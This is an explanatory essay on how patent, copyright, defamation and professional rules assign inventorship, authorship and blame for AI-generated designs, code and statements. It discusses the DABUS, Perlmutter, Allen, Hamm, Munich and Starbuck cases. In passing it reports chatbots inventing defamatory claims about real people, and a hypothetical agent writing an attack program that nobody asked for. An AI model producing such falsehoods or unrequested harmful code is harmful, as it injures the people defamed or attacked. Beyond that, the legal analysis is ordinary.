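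Such light checking is tolerable when all the possible inventors are human, because people who have been left out can complain. An engineer whose manager takes the credit loses recognition and perhaps money, and can go to court. Shchetynin and colleagues point out that an AI system can't. When a person is falsely named as the inventor of a design that an AI generated autonomously, there is therefore no left-out inventor who could object. A competitor might challenge the false name, but usually has no reason to until the patent interferes with its business.

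There is little data on how often patent applicants do not disclose AI's role in an invention. Managing IP's *Professor and practitioner* cites a February 2019 survey by the publication *Patent Strategy*. Among in-house lawyers who said that a machine had been involved in creating one of their inventions, 77% had not disclosed its role in the patent application or did not know whether they had. This is weak evidence of false naming because the survey is old, the article does not give the number of respondents, and a machine can be involved without conceiving anything. The survey suggests only that leaving out a machine's role was common before today's AI systems existed.

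*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) suggests that organisations may credit employees with broad inventive contributions so that they can patent discoveries made largely by machines. This is plausible, because the patent is valuable and the office is unlikely to question an employee's claimed contribution.

### The honest form that failed

Thaler tested what happens when an applicant names a human and also tells the patent office about the AI. In December 2023 he filed a new inventor form for a British application, naming himself. His earlier forms for that application had identified no human inventor. In an attached note, he wrote that he had built, trained and used DABUS, but that it had conceived the invention independently. He said he had given it only general knowledge of the field and had not built it to solve any particular problem, and he accepted that he was "not an inventor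 under traditional criteria".

A hearing officer at the patent office rejected the form because the file showed that Thaler had never believed he was the inventor. Thaler appealed to the High Court, which decided *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* in September 2025. The deputy judge, Michael Tappin, disregarded the earlier forms because a person's beliefs can change, and looked only at what Thaler had filed in December 2023.

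Tappin took his test from the Supreme Court's judgment in Thaler's earlier case. Under that test, it is not the office's role to check whether a "genuine and plausible" statement of inventorship is correct, but the office may reject one that is "obviously defective". He imagined an applicant who lists himself and a Dr X as inventors, then adds that Dr X devised the invention and that the applicant himself is merely Dr X's employer. The office can see the mistake without investigating. Thaler's form was obviously defective in the same way, because he stated in a note that DABUS had devised the invention.

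Thaler argued that nobody knew how much a person had to contribute to an AI-generated invention, so he could reasonably believe that he had done enough. He suggested four things that might make someone the inventor: designing or training the system, causing it to generate the invention, owning it, or being the first person to appreciate the output. The judge declined to say what would be enough. He also gave little weight to the German and Swiss rulings in Thaler's favour, because they applied different legislation. It therefore remains unclear whether the chemist in Case A could be the "actual deviser" of the compound under British law.

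Thaler also complained that the office was treating him worse for being open. He said an applicant who named themselves and never mentioned AI would have faced no objection. The judge replied that this was "no doubt correct" but could not affect the result. He suggested someone might consider requiring applicants to identify AI-generated inventions, and believed the USPTO already did so. The USPTO's guidance of November 2025 contains no such requirement.

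The ruling is a sound reading of the British statute, but it discourages applicants from recording that no person devised the invention. If a drug company's compound later hurt someone, an investigator would want to know early on that nobody at the company had worked out its structure.

### The inventor's oath

Matt Hervey, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, told Managing IP that American inventors swear, under penalty of fine or imprisonment, that they believe they are the original inventors. British law has no equivalent for the inventor at this stage, because the applicant, often a company, makes the statement of inventorship.

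The oath is the best evidence for the view that naming a human creates accountability, because a particular person must vouch for something and can be punished for lying. If the chemist in Case A knows that the compound came entirely from the system and signs anyway, they could be committing an offence.

However, the oath concerns what the signer believes. A chemist who sincerely thinks that setting the target and forwarding the result amounts to inventing is mistaken, not lying. Prosecutors would struggle to prove a lie while lawyers still disagree about which prompts are specific enough to count as inventing. The oath also covers only the origin of the invention, not whether the compound is safe, whether anyone tested it for respiratory toxicity or whether the company will handle samples carefully.

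### A wrong name can invalidate the patent

The more likely penalty for naming the wrong people is losing the patent. US law lets patent owners correct such errors, and Congress has removed the requirement that the error be innocent. In *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, decided on 2 April 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit considered what happens when correction is impossible.

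Fortress sells railings and owned two patents on a cable barrier. Two people at Fortress developed the barrier with Alfonso Lin and Hua-Ping Huang, who worked for a quality-control contractor in China and suggested changes to the mechanism that tightens the cables. The patents named only the two people at Fortress as inventors. After Fortress sued Digger, a competitor, for infringement, the contractor's role became known and Fortress agreed that Lin and Huang were co-inventors. Fortress found Lin and added him as an inventor, but Huang had left his job years earlier and Fortress could not trace him.

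The statute allows a court to correct the list of inventors only after notice to "all parties concerned" and a hearing. Fortress argued that Huang was not a concerned party because being added could only benefit him. According to IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court’s View That Omission of Coinventor Invalidates Patent* (2026), the judges answered that neither they nor Fortress knew whether he would benefit, and that the statute is not limited to people with money at stake. They also held that naming one true inventor is not enough. Since nobody could notify Huang, the court could not correct the patents, and both were invalid.

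Fortress Iron's *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026), filed a month later, objected that the ruling gives every co-inventor, even one who has signed away all rights, a "de facto kill switch". It argued that an employee who moved to a competitor could destroy the former employer's patent by refusing to be named. Fortress also reported that it had since found Huang and asked the USPTO to add him.

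All the inventors in *Fortress Iron* were human, but lawyers soon saw what the reasoning might mean for AI. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) imagines a lawsuit in which the patent owner's internal documents show that an AI system conceived the whole invention. Fortress could have saved its patents by finding Huang in time, but this owner would have no human inventor to substitute for the wrong one, so there would appear to be no way to save the patent. According to 商傳媒, Nixon Peabody goes further, warning that one claim without a human inventor might invalidate the entire patent, including claims that people did conceive.

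The extension seems reasonable, because the correction provision covers both naming people who are not inventors and leaving inventors out. But no court appears to have ruled yet on a patent that names a human for something an AI system conceived. *Thaler v. Vidal* doesn't settle the question, because the judges did not discuss conception, as Foley & Lardner (2022) noted. The USPTO's guidance does not bind courts, and Nixon Peabody observed in its alert, reported in mid-November 2026, that judges had not yet given a view on it. Shchetynin and colleagues consider the lack of case law so serious that they propose creating test cases deliberately.

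A challenger would also struggle to prove the facts. Courts presume that a patent is valid, so a challenger must produce clear and convincing evidence that it is not. IPWatchdog points out that records too thin to show who conceived an invention also can't prove that the named person did not. In court, a company may be better off with few records than with complete records showing that the AI system conceived the invention.

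Companies have other reasons to keep records. A buyer or licensee may want proof of who invented what before paying for the patent. The presumption of validity also does not help in a derivation proceeding, which is a dispute over whether one applicant took the invention from another. IPWatchdog therefore recommends a dated statement by the actual inventor describing the solution and what the AI system contributed, along with the rejected candidates and the reasons for rejecting them. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg advises keeping prompts, outputs and any changes people made.

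### What the chemist's name adds in Case A

The human-inventor requirement helps the injured technician a little. If the patent office publishes the chemist's name, the technician's lawyer knows whom to question. The chemist can say which system the company used, what the request was, what explanation the system returned, and perhaps whether anyone mentioned a risk to the lungs. Without the published name, finding the chemist in a large company could take a while.

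But the outside laboratory already knows that the sample came from the drug company, and the lawyer could ask the company who worked on the compound. The chemist may also know little about the decisions that mattered most, such as why nobody checked the compound for respiratory toxicity and who approved sending it out. If the request was as broad as in the original case, the chemist can't explain the design either. Step 2 fails on those facts, and the patent office's ordinary procedure would not reveal that failure.

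The records that patent lawyers recommend keeping could be more useful than the inventor's name for assigning responsibility for harm. A list of rejected compounds, with reasons, might show that the company had discarded some as toxic and so knew what to look for. But companies keep these records to prove who had an idea, so the records may contain nothing about safety. A company worried about its patent also has some reason not to create them.

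Losing the patent would not help the technician. The company would lose its exclusive right to the compound, and competitors could then make it, subject to whatever safety rules apply. Competitors would also need a reason to challenge the patent, which is normally that it keeps them from selling a profitable product. If the company abandoned the compound because it had injured the technician's lungs, probably nobody would go to court over who invented it.

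## Copyright's human author and AI-written code

Nobody has to apply for copyright. In the United States, it begins when someone creates a work, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's court filing *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Most programs, unlike patented inventions, therefore never come before an official who could ask who wrote them. The human-author requirement usually matters only when someone tries to register a work or sues over a copy.

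Under American law, a work that no human wrote has no copyright, so anyone may copy it without infringing copyright. The law does not assign it a substitute author.

### A picture by the Creativity Machine

Thaler tested this rule as well. In 2018 he applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture he said another of his AI systems, the Creativity Machine, had generated on its own. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, he listed the machine as the sole author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused the application. A federal district court upheld the refusal in 2023, and the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit agreed in March 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*.

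Judge Patricia Millett's opinion relied on parts of the Copyright Act that make sense only if authors are human. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. After an author dies, a widow, widower, child or grandchild can exercise some of the author's rights, and an application for registration must give the author's nationality or domicile. The court concluded that the Act makes humanity "a necessary condition for authorship", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). None of these provisions addresses harm that a work might cause.

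Thaler also argued that the picture was a work made for hire, a category in which the employer is the legal author of work by its staff. Reed Smith's *DC Circuit Affirms AI Cannot Be Author Under Copyright Act* explains that the argument failed because the human-author requirement applies to those works too. A company can be a program's legal author if an employee wrote it, but not if only its AI system did.

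Thaler's last argument was that he had made the picture himself by creating the machine. Bloomberg Law's *Denial of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025) reports that the judges held he had waived this argument. They therefore left open whether a person who builds and uses an AI system can be the author of its output. Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules* calls this gap crucial. Few applicants other than Thaler want to credit a machine, so most future disputes will probably concern that open question. Wolters Kluwer's commentary *Thaler v. Perlmutter* welcomes the decision but expects its practical effect to be "thin".

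Thaler asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether AI output can be copyrighted "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". The court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the denial left the D.C. Circuit's ruling in place.

### How much control a prompt gives

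The Copyright Office had meanwhile addressed people who claim authorship of what they prompt AI to produce. Its report, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), followed a consultation that drew more than 10,000 comments. The Office considers how far a person controlled the work's expression, such as the particular shapes in a picture or the wording of a text. Writers keep full protection when they use AI as an aid, but purely AI-generated material is not protected. Prompts alone do not give a user enough control.

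According to IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025), the Office accepted that a very detailed prompt can contain the user's own expression. However, the user cannot control what the system does with the prompt. Prompting repeatedly does not give the user a claim to copyright either. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* reports that the Office compared this to claiming copyright as a reward for hard work, which the Supreme Court had rejected in an earlier case. People can still own the copyright in whatever they wrote or drew themselves, if it remains visible in the output, and in any sufficiently creative changes they make afterwards.

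Jason Allen is challenging this approach in federal court in Colorado (*Allen v. Perlmutter*). A picture he made with the image generator Midjourney won first place in the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. By his own account, he entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney returned four images each time, and he chose one, asked for variations on it and picked a favourite. He then touched it up in Photoshop and increased its resolution.

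Allen compares his use of Midjourney to a photographer's use of a camera. The Copyright Office answered in January 2026 that he was more like a collector who commissions a painting, gives the artist general directions and looks at several attempts before accepting one. It argued that his 624 attempts are evidence against him, because a user who determined the result would not need so many. It also pointed to a case in which the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve quite different pitchers. The court had not ruled by July 2026, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described the case.

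A ruling against Allen might not settle much about code. The Office says in its filing that the case does not concern systems released from early 2025 onward that let people edit an image step by step in plain English. Allen could only accept a whole image or reject it and try again. Someone working with a coding agent has considerably more control, because they can tell it to rewrite one function and leave the rest alone. The Office also limited the conclusion about prompts in its 2025 report to the technology then generally available.

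### The duty to disclose AI's part

A judge in Thaler's British patent case suggested that someone might consider making applicants identify AI-generated inventions. US copyright law already requires a similar disclosure. Anyone who registers a work with more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material must say so, describe what the human author contributed and exclude the rest from the claim. The description can be very short. For software, applicants can exclude "source code generated by artificial intelligence" without identifying the lines, according to Carlton Fields' *AI Makes Securing Copyright Protection for Software Code Tricky*.

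Allen's application named him as the sole author and did not mention AI. The Office found out only because the prize had made the picture national news. It then asked for his prompts, which he refused to provide, saying that doing so could be like explaining a magic trick. The Office accepted that his edits contained some creative work of his own and offered to register them if he excluded the image Midjourney had generated. He declined, so it refused to register anything.

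An applicant who hides AI's role and isn't caught gets a certificate, and courts presume that its facts are correct, including the author's name. A court can cancel the registration later. In *Oliver v. Meow Wolf*, a 2023 case that the Office cites, a court did so because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material someone else had created.

Applicants who disclose AI's role do better under copyright rules than under patent rules, so they have less reason to lie about who made what. Thaler lost a British patent application after crediting DABUS, whereas a copyright applicant who discloses the use of AI still gets a registration for the human part. The US Copyright Office said it had registered hundreds of works incorporating AI-generated material by January 2025, and a year later it put the number in the thousands.

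But the duty applies only to people who choose to register, and somebody who wants an attack program for a crime will not. The statement would also be of little use to an accident investigator, because it need not identify the AI system, the person who ran it or what the program can do. Omitting the statement puts the registration at risk regardless of how harmful the program is.

### When nobody wrote the code

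The best American precedent for AI-written code is *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a case about human programmers. A woman who knew no programming language had told them what tasks a program should perform and how it should sort data, but she wrote none of the code. The appeals court held that someone who "merely describes" what a work should do is not one of its authors. By the same reasoning, people who describe a program to an AI system and accept what it writes are not authors. Unlike the programmers in *Payday*, the AI system cannot be an author either.

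Much new software may be in this position. Bloomberg Law's *Vibe Coding Adds More Cracks to Software’s Thin Copyright Shield* (2026) describes how widespread "vibe coding" has become. In vibe coding, a person explains in ordinary language what a program should do and an AI system writes it. Lee (2026), in *Vibe Coding Authorship*, considers the Copyright Office's view of authorship restrictive and says that vibe coding has led to "a copyright contraction".

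A leak in 2026 showed why this could matter for dangerous programs. On 31 March the AI company Anthropic accidentally released the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code, and others republished it. Anthropic sent copyright notices to the sites hosting the copies. Lenczner Slaght's *AI Writes Your Code. The Law Might Not Protect It* (2026) notes that the head of Claude Code had earlier said he relied almost entirely on the tool to write the company's software. Anthropic has no copyright to enforce in any parts of the code that no human authored.

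The analyst in Case C has a weaker claim to authorship than the woman in *Payday*, who knew she was ordering a program. The analyst asked only for an assessment of a client's defences. The security firm cannot be the author through its employee, because no employee wrote the code. The AI company built a general-purpose agent and did not decide what this program would contain. Under American law, the program therefore almost certainly has no author.

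Without copyright, the firm cannot send websites a valid copyright takedown notice when it learns that copies are circulating, which makes the damage slightly harder to contain. The loss is probably small, since many sites would remove an attack program for other reasons and criminals would ignore the notice. Even with copyright, the firm would have had a right to object to copies but no duty to do so. If it had sued the criminal, any damages would have compensated the firm for the copying, and none would have gone to the injured patient.

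### Prompted images in Chinese courts

Chinese courts have sometimes been more generous to people who write prompts. In *Li Yunkai v. Liu Yuanchun*, Liu reposted an image that Li had made with an AI tool and posted online. According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, the court found infringement because Li had determined certain details of the image through the prompts. In another case, the claimant generated an image with AI and altered it with editing software. Two businesses that used the image without permission had to pay compensation.

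The edited image might also have received some protection in the United States, at least for the changes. *Li* is harder to reconcile with the American approach, because the Copyright Office would probably treat the prompts as ideas that the system turned into a picture. The disagreement is about how much a person must decide to count as the author. In both Chinese cases, the claimant had at least wanted an image and influenced how it looked.

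The analyst in Case C made no decisions about the attack program, so the reasoning in *Li* would give no basis for finding an author. Suppose instead that the analyst had specified how the program should get into the network and then revised the code. A Chinese court might consider the analyst an author, and an American court might too, at least of the revisions. The same work would make it hard for the analyst to deny knowing what the program was for. Evidence of authorship can therefore also be evidence of knowledge, which matters in criminal law whether or not anyone holds copyright.

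### The British rule for works without a human author

British law would give the program an author even on the original facts. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is taken to be whoever undertook the "arrangements necessary" to create it. Protection lasts 50 years from the work's creation. India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore have similar rules, though courts in all these places have had little occasion to apply them.

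Lord Young, the minister who introduced the British bill, called it the first copyright legislation anywhere to deal specifically with artificial intelligence. He wanted people to be able to invest in AI systems with confidence. The government also had in mind weather maps, statistical data and the output of expert systems, which were valuable but not clearly covered by copyright at the time.

The rule covers only original works, and British courts now take "original" to mean that a work expresses its author's own creative choices and "personal touch". It is hard to see how a work with no human author could do that. The UK government thinks a court would be unlikely to hold that the rule can never apply, because Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect, but says it is unclear what would count as an original work by a machine.

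In its March 2026 report, the UK government proposed to keep monitoring section 9(3) and to remove it unless evidence of its value appears. It found minimal evidence that anyone uses the rule, and 78% of the people who answered this part of its online survey did not want to keep it. OpenAI told the government that removal would not affect it, because it claims no copyright in what its systems generate. The IPKat's *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* describes the section as under review, with a preference for removal, while RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* calls removal likely. Without section 9(3), the attack program would probably have no author in Britain either.

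### Could "arrangements necessary" identify who is responsible?

The wording is attractive to anyone looking for a responsible party because, as with the German test for inventors, someone would nearly always qualify, even for an autonomously generated design. "Arrangements" could also include tasks that matter for safety, such as choosing the system, setting it up and deciding what it may access.

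It is less clear whom the wording would identify in Case C. The government thinks the author of a general-purpose AI system's output will usually be the person who entered the prompt, which would be the analyst, as user. Yet the analyst never asked for a program. The security firm, as deployer, has a good claim on the ordinary meaning of the words, because it obtained the agent and took on the client. Lord Young's aim of encouraging investment also fits the firm better than the analyst, who invested nothing. The same aim could support the AI company, as developer, since it presumably spent far more on the agent than the firm did. But the company arranged nothing for this client or program, so its claim seems the weakest.

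The patient came to harm after the firm had left a working attack program in a shared folder for months and a criminal had obtained a copy. Whoever the deemed author was, section 9(3) would not address how the firm stored the program, because it concerns only the arrangements for creating a work. A firm that deleted such programs the same day would be their author on the same terms.

If the analyst were deemed the author, a rule that made authors pay would charge someone who never opened the program and did not know what it was. Mukherjee and Chang warn that difficulty in tracing who did what with an AI system can create moral "crumple zones", meaning people who absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

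Copyright law doesn't use authorship to decide who is liable, even for infringement. If an AI system's output copies somebody else's work, the UK government says that the user, the system's provider and anyone who deals in the copies may all be liable, depending on what each of them did. Many respondents to its consultation wanted both developers and users to be liable, with developers bearing more of the liability. Defamation law and scholarly journals do hold authors accountable for what they publish, but under rules separate from copyright. Mukherjee and Chang's reform proposal also separates ownership from liability. It would give copyright to the person who directed the AI system's work, and deal with injuries through strict or no-fault liability schemes aimed largely at businesses.

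The British rule would not help the hospital identify anyone either. Britain does not require copyright to be registered, so people who claim to own it have to prove it. The hospital's investigators would need the security firm's records to find out who ran the agent, and with those records they would not need section 9(3). The rule would also treat a criminal who used an agent to write an attack program as the program's author, but the criminal would have no reason to claim the copyright.

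## Legal and professional rules that use authorship to assign blame

Some rules do use authorship to decide whom to blame. They define authors quite differently than patent and copyright law do, because their drafters were thinking about harm.

### Authors, editors and publishers in defamation law

Defamation means publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In England and Wales, a claimant could traditionally sue almost anyone who helped to spread the statement, including the shop that sold the newspaper. Section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996, headed *Responsibility for publication*, gives a defence to anyone who can show that they were not the statement's author, editor or publisher, took reasonable care, and had no reason to believe they were contributing to a defamatory publication. Since the Defamation Act 2013, courts cannot hear a claim against anyone else if the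 claimant could reasonably have sued the author, editor or publisher.

The 1996 Act defines the author as "the originator of the statement", which is similar to the "actual deviser" of British patent law. But the definition excludes anyone who did not intend their statement to be published at all. If a thief sells a woman's private diary to a newspaper, she is not its author under the Act, although she wrote it and owns the copyright. The editor is whoever has editorial responsibility for the content or for the decision to publish it. The publisher is a business that issues material to the public.

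If a newspaper prints a defamatory sentence written by an AI system, the claimant can sue the newspaper as publisher, or whoever approved the sentence as editor, without finding an author. It is unclear who originates such a sentence, but this matters less than it would in patent law.

Defamation law does not cover the attack program in Case C because the program contains no statement about anyone. The law's definitions would also fit the case poorly. The analyst did not write the program or mean to release it, and the security firm left it in a shared folder but did not issue it to the public. A rule that depends on a decision to publish would not cover that kind of carelessness.

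### The speaker and the speechwriter

American securities law forbids anyone to "make" an untrue statement about something important to investors. The leading case on who makes a statement is the US Supreme Court's *Janus Capital Group, Inc. v. First Derivative Traders* (2011). An investment adviser had helped prepare prospectuses for a legally separate fund, and investors said the prospectuses were misleading. The Court held, five to four, that the adviser had not made the statements, even if it was significantly involved in drafting them, because the fund had the final say over their content.

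According to Cooley's *Supreme Court limits 10b5 liability to companies and company officials*, the maker of a statement is whoever has "ultimate authority over the statement", including what it says and whether to issue it. The court added that attributing a statement to a person or company is strong evidence that they made it. Bloomberg BNA's *Whether the Supreme Court's Decision in Janus Applies to Government* (2014) summarises the result as treating the speaker, not the speechwriter, as the maker.

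Copyright law would start by treating the speechwriter as a speech's author. Under *Janus*, a company that issues a false earnings report is its maker whether an employee, a consultant or an AI system drafted it. Nobody has to work out who or what wrote each sentence, but people who did most of the drafting can escape liability.

In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the Supreme Court held that someone who neither wrote nor controlled a false statement can still be liable for knowingly sending it out with intent to defraud. Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, emailed prospective investors that a company had $10 million in confirmed assets, although it had recently reported total assets of less than $400,000. His boss had supplied the text and told him to send it, so Lorenzo was not the statement's maker. The court held that he had nevertheless broken other parts of the same rule, which prohibit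 fraudulent schemes.

### Responsible "in whole or in part"

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites and their users from being treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It does not protect anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information. Several people or companies can meet this definition at once.

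In a 2008 case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, a federal appeals court held that a website loses the protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The site had designed questions that required users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then used their answers to match them.

A developer whose chatbot invents an accusation would find it hard to claim Section 230 protection by arguing that somebody else provided the accusation. The developer's best argument is that the chatbot recombines other people's text in response to a user's request. This is more convincing when the chatbot repeats a falsehood from a website than when the claim appears nowhere else. Even without Section 230 protection, the developer is liable only if the claimant proves defamation or some other legal wrong.

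### A chatbot's statement as its operator's own

German courts have been the most willing to treat AI-written falsehoods as statements by the company that runs the system. heise online's *LG Hamburg* (2025) describes an early example. xAI's chatbot, Grok, had posted a false claim that the campaign organisation Campact was financed with taxpayers' money, and Hamburg's regional court temporarily prohibited xAI from spreading it. The court held that xAI was responsible for Grok's posts because it ran the account, and that by presenting the statements there, xAI had at least adopted them as its own.

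A higher court in Hamm considered the autonomy defence much more fully in May 2026. A cosmetic clinic had put a chatbot on its website. In April 2025 somebody asked it whether the clinic's two managing directors, known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic surgery. The chatbot said they were, but neither man had that qualification. It also gave them two other specialist titles that do not exist. A consumer association sued.

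The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously by calculating probabilities, so no human had decided what it would say. The clinic also said that a contractor had built the system and trained it only on the clinic's own accurate texts. In the judgment, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has posted online, the judges accepted that nobody may have decided on the individual answers, but they attributed the answers to the clinic because it had chosen to use the chatbot and had enough control over it. As evidence of that control, they noted that the clinic had easily stopped the false answers after the complaint by adding an instruction and a keyword filter.

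The judges also refused to treat the chatbot as a third party whose wrongdoing the clinic had failed to prevent. Even if they had, they would have ruled against the clinic, because patients were obviously going to ask about qualifications and a careful business would have realised that the chatbot might invent an answer. The court left open whether a company is responsible for falsehoods that a user provokes with leading questions, and it allowed a further appeal.

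DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the ruling with a 2024 Canadian one, in which a tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares. The airline had tried to disclaim the advice by suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

Later in May 2026, Munich's regional court applied similar reasoning to Google. Its search engine sometimes shows an AI Overview, an AI-written summary, above the usual links. When people searched for a publishing house together with the word for "scam", which the search box suggested, the overview answered yes and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. It also connected the publisher with dubious companies that the publisher had no ties to. None of the linked pages made that connection.

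In LG München I (2026), Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and had to act only when notified of an obvious violation. The judges held that its AI overview was Google's own statement, because Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence its algorithms. They also rejected the argument that users could check the links, because being able to disprove a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it.

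The judges also noticed that Google's position would leave a gap in responsibility. The publisher could not sue the owners of the linked websites, because they had never made the accusation. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publisher would have no adequate remedy against anyone for falsehoods that take some investigation to detect. The court was reluctant to accept this gap and avoided it by attributing the statement to Google, which ran the system.

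Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes the Munich reasoning as treating Google's part as "authorship rather than retrieval", and sees the German rulings as converging. "Authorship" is a reasonable word here if it isn't confused with authorship in copyright law. German copyright protects only a person's own intellectual creation, so the clinic's chatbot answers and Google's overview very probably have no author in that sense. The courts still held the companies responsible for them, without needing to find a human who had composed the words.

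The rulings have limits. All three courts ordered a company to stop making certain statements, and the Munich judges pointed out that such an order does not require fault. The clinic also had to pay €260 towards the association's warning letter. None of the claimants won compensation for an injury, and a claim of that kind would be a better test for dangerous designs. The law may also change on appeal. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that Google intends to challenge the Munich decision.

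### American courts look for a person at fault

In the United States, claimants have had more trouble proving fault than attributing AI output to a company. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT generated a claim that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. The journalist who received the claim soon found out that it was untrue and did not publish it. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial in *Walters v. OpenAI*.

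A Delaware Superior Court judge examined that ruling in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). By her account, Walters lost partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have believed the output, given the warnings OpenAI had shown. He also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI "had any way of knowing" that this particular output would probably be false. His argument that OpenAI knew in general that its system made things up was not enough.

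Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, may have more success with his defamation suit against Google. He alleges that Google's AI systems invented accusations of sexual assault and a criminal record, and he lists 22 statements from August to October 2025. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss his case, deciding only that he might be able to prove that Google defamed him. Google had assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory, and it did not include Section 230 among its three grounds for dismissal.

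Both sides accept for now that Starbuck is a public figure. American constitutional law therefore requires him to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. When the defendant is a company, he has to prove that the people there who were responsible for the publication had this state of mind. He cannot rely on the state of mind of a chatbot or of the company as a whole.

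If no employee saw a statement before the system produced it, this requirement could protect the company completely. Starbuck answers that he warned Google by writing to its legal department twice, in July and August 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared. Adams thought it possible that the letters reached employees who could have corrected the problem and did nothing. Starbuck also relies on the chatbot's "admissions" that Google had engineered it to be biased against him and that it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams allowed these at this early stage, though she called the theory of deliberate bias "sensational". They are much weaker evidence than the letters, since his case is that the system makes things up.

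The same distinction could matter for designs. A developer may be able to say that none of its staff knew what its system would produce for a particular user. That becomes harder once someone has sent the developer a letter describing the hazard, and the letter would matter more in court than who is named as the inventor on a patent.

### When instructions injure people

Besides defamation, American courts have considered when a publisher is responsible for physical harm caused by instructions it published.

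In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat, and both became so ill they needed liver transplants. Putnam had bought copies of the book from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited it. A federal appeals court held that the strict rules on defective products apply to physical things and not to the ideas in a book. It also held that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts unless it takes that duty on, for example by guaranteeing them.

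*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) reached the opposite result. A man had murdered three people with the help of a manual for contract killers, and the victims' families sued its publisher, Paladin. For the purposes of its motion, Paladin conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book. Another appeals court held that the constitutional protection of free speech did not bar the families' suit against Paladin for aiding the murders. The court indicated that merely foreseeing misuse might not be enough to remove that protection. Paladin later settled, so no jury decided the case.

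*Winter* depended on what kind of thing had caused the injury and whether the publisher had a duty to check it, while *Rice* depended on intent. Neither publisher had written its book, and the court in *Rice* did not need to find authorship to let the claim proceed.

*Winter* would give an AI company limited protection. A company whose chatbot gives wrong advice about mushrooms cannot say, as Putnam could, that someone else wrote the errors, particularly if an American court reasoned like the one in Munich. The judges in *Winter* also distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which courts treat as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass. They suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product too. The protection for ideas does not cover the compound in Case A anyway, because a physical sample injured the technician.

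*Rice* does not fit any of the example cases, because no developer, deployer or user in them wanted anyone hurt. It would fit a company that sold criminals an agent that writes attack programs and advertised it for that purpose. That company could not defend itself by saying that the agent had written every program.

### Signatures that carry duties

Some professions assign responsibility to named people before anything goes wrong. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, expects each author to have contributed substantially to the research and helped write or critically revise the paper. Each must also approve the final version and agree to be accountable for the work, including ensuring that any questions about its accuracy are investigated. The committee says that chatbots should not be listed as authors because they cannot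 be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality. Human authors must disclose how they used AI and take responsibility for what it produced.

Both this rule and the DABUS rulings exclude machines. The editors do so because a machine can't answer for mistakes, whereas the courts asked who could hold and transfer a right.

State licensing laws hold American engineers to a stricter rule. A licensed engineer must put a personal seal on certain plans, such as those for a public building, and may seal only work done under their "responsible charge", meaning their direct control and personal supervision. An engineer who seals someone else's drawings without supervising the work can be disciplined even if the building never fails.

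The following table compares the two rules with what US patent law asks of an inventor.

| | Inventor on a US patent | Author in a medical journal | Engineer who seals a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty to review** | None on safety. The inventor swears only to a belief about who invented it. | Must approve the final version and help resolve doubts about it. | Must have supervised the work. |
| **Power to refuse** | Little. An employer with rights to the invention can file a substitute statement if the inventor won't sign. | Can refuse to approve the paper. | Can withhold the seal, without which the authorities will normally reject the plan. |
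| **Sanction** | Punishment for a knowingly false oath. The owner may lose the patent. | Correction or retraction, and possibly discipline by an employer. | Loss of the licence to practise. |

Missouri's licensing board applied the engineers' rule after two suspended walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981, killing 114 people. Jack Gillum, who headed the engineering firm, had sealed the structural drawings. The steel fabricator later proposed a change that doubled the load on the critical connections. Gillum's firm approved it, though nobody there had calculated whether the connections would hold. Gillum and his project engineer, Daniel Duncan, argued that engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator. The board revoked both licences, and a state appeals court upheld its decision in 1988. Gillum was held responsible for Duncan's failures as well as his own because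 his seal was on the drawings.

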